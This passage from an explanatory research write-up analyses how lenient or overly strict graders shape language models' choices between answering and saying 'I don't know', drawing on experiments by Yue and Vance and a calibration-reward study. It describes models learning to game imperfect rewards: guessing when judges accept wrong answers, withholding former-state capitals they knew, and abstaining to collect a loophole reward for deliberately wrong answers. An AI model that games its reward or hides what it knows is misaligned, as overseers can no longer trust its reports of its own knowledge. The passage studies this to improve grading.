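p + 0.3(1 − p) − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.4p − 0.4,

which is above zero when p is greater than 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. A learner that is 35% sure now gains 0.09 points on average by answering, although with correct grading it would lose 0.30.

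For any penalty L, if the grader accepts a share a of wrong answers, the confidence above which answering beats "I don't know" falls from t to (t − a)/(1 − a). With a = 0.3, this threshold falls from 75% to 64% at L = 3, but only from 90% to 86% at L = 9, so leniency does less harm when the penalty is high. If a is larger than t, guessing always scores higher on average than "I don't know". In Lee and colleagues' figures, for example, Llama 3 8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's plainly worded wrong answers, so with L = 1 an answer that was certain to be wrong would still earn 0.06 points on average.

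A designer who knows the grader's error rate can compensate with a larger penalty. If the grader passes 30% of wrong answers, an answer with a 50% chance of being right passes 65% of the time, so setting the penalty L to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, restores the 50% threshold for answering. This assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. If the grader passes fluent or detailed mistakes more often, the learner can raise its score by writing its mistakes that way, and no single penalty corrects for that.

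Yue and Vance (2026) observed the effect of lenient grading during training in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 runs, they trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or abstain. An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so the models were meant to answer only when they were more than 50% likely to be right. One of the graders, a Qwen model with no access to the right answers, accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers. After training with this grader, Llama 3.1 8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key.

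When the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the learner memorised that answer for that question, with little effect on its answers to new questions. The harm came because the learner also learned that, in general, it was rewarded for answering rather than saying "I don't know".

### When a grader rejects right answers

Grading errors in the other direction raise the threshold for answering. If a grader rejects a share b of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, then at L = 1 answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when p is above 0.5/(1 − b). If b is more than half, "I don't know" has the higher expected score even when the learner is certain of its answer.

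One of Yue and Vance's answer keys had this fault. It accepted only answers that matched short reference strings, so it rejected 37 to 39% of right answers. By this formula, that raises the threshold to about 80%. Llama trained with that key abstained on 70% of new questions, and the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, ended up abstaining on every question in four of six runs.

When the rejections concentrate on one kind of question, the learner can stop answering that kind almost entirely. Yue and Vance wanted to stop models from answering everything, so they made the Qwen judge stricter, so that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of the correct answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that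 answer a 96% chance of being correct, and the strict setting required more than 98%.

Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 other former states. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, including the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still named nearly all the present-day capitals it could name before. Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by setting the grades on the 12 training answers by hand. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, rejecting those 12 instead of accepting them raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 5% to 90% on capitals Llama could name before training.

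In this case, the overseer doubts something the learner knows. Llama went further than its own judge, withholding most of the former capitals that the judge would have accepted. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem, because the model abstained less on other kinds of question. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

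A grader with no knowledge of its own did better. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and used the most common one as the key if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points (out of 100) of those trained with the answer key, and they answered "I don't know" for only about a tenth of the former capitals they had known. Because the labels come from the learner, they match its misconceptions as well as its knowledge, so the method is weaker for an overconfident model. On one dataset, Qwen's most common answer was right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed, and with the cut-off at 20 it learned to answer almost every question.

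These were small models answering short questions, and Yue and Vance didn't establish whether whole categories disappear in the same way from longer responses.

### "I don't know" or "I would rather not say"?

An overseer who reads "I don't know" can't tell whether the model lacks the answer or has learned to withhold it. An answer key doesn't help, because it lists the correct answers but not which of them the model could give.

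When Yue and Vance prevented the trained Llama model from producing the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had previously declined to answer about. Answering was worthwhile at any accuracy above 50%, so this is some evidence that those abstentions didn't reflect ignorance.

A correct answer when the learner is forced to respond doesn't always mean that it was wrong to abstain. A learner that is 40% sure should abstain at L = 1, and if it is well calibrated, it will be right 40% of the time when forced. Accuracy on forced answers therefore has to be compared with the threshold for abstaining, and even then an average can mislead. A model that gets half of its declined questions right may have had an even chance on each, or it may have known half of them perfectly and none of the rest. Asking each question many times can distinguish these cases.

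Wrong answers are harder to interpret. When Yue and Vance forced answers from the four Qwen runs that had collapsed into constant abstention, the models got 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% before training. Without the earlier score, a reader would conclude that the models had abstained because they knew almost nothing. The drop from 26% shows that training did more than make them reluctant to answer, but not whether it erased the knowledge or only made it harder to elicit. A model that had learned to hide answers could also give wrong ones when forced, and its score could be just as low.

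There is some evidence that models learn to abstain because the reward can favor wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied models trained to state how confident they were in their answers. Some rewards for this kind of training give the best score to a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence. For example, if the reward is minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), that answer gets 0, while a real attempt with 60% confidence and a 60% chance of being right averages −0.24. The experiments counted abstentions as wrong, so "I don't know" was an easy way to give a deliberately wrong answer.

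As the models' accuracy fell during such training, they generally abstained more. Rewards without the loophole generally reduced abstention. The paper concludes that the models mostly used abstention to collect the reward for a wrong answer. The pattern fits that conclusion, but lower accuracy and more abstention would also occur together if the models had become less sure. The paper does not establish why they abstained when unsure instead of attempting an answer.
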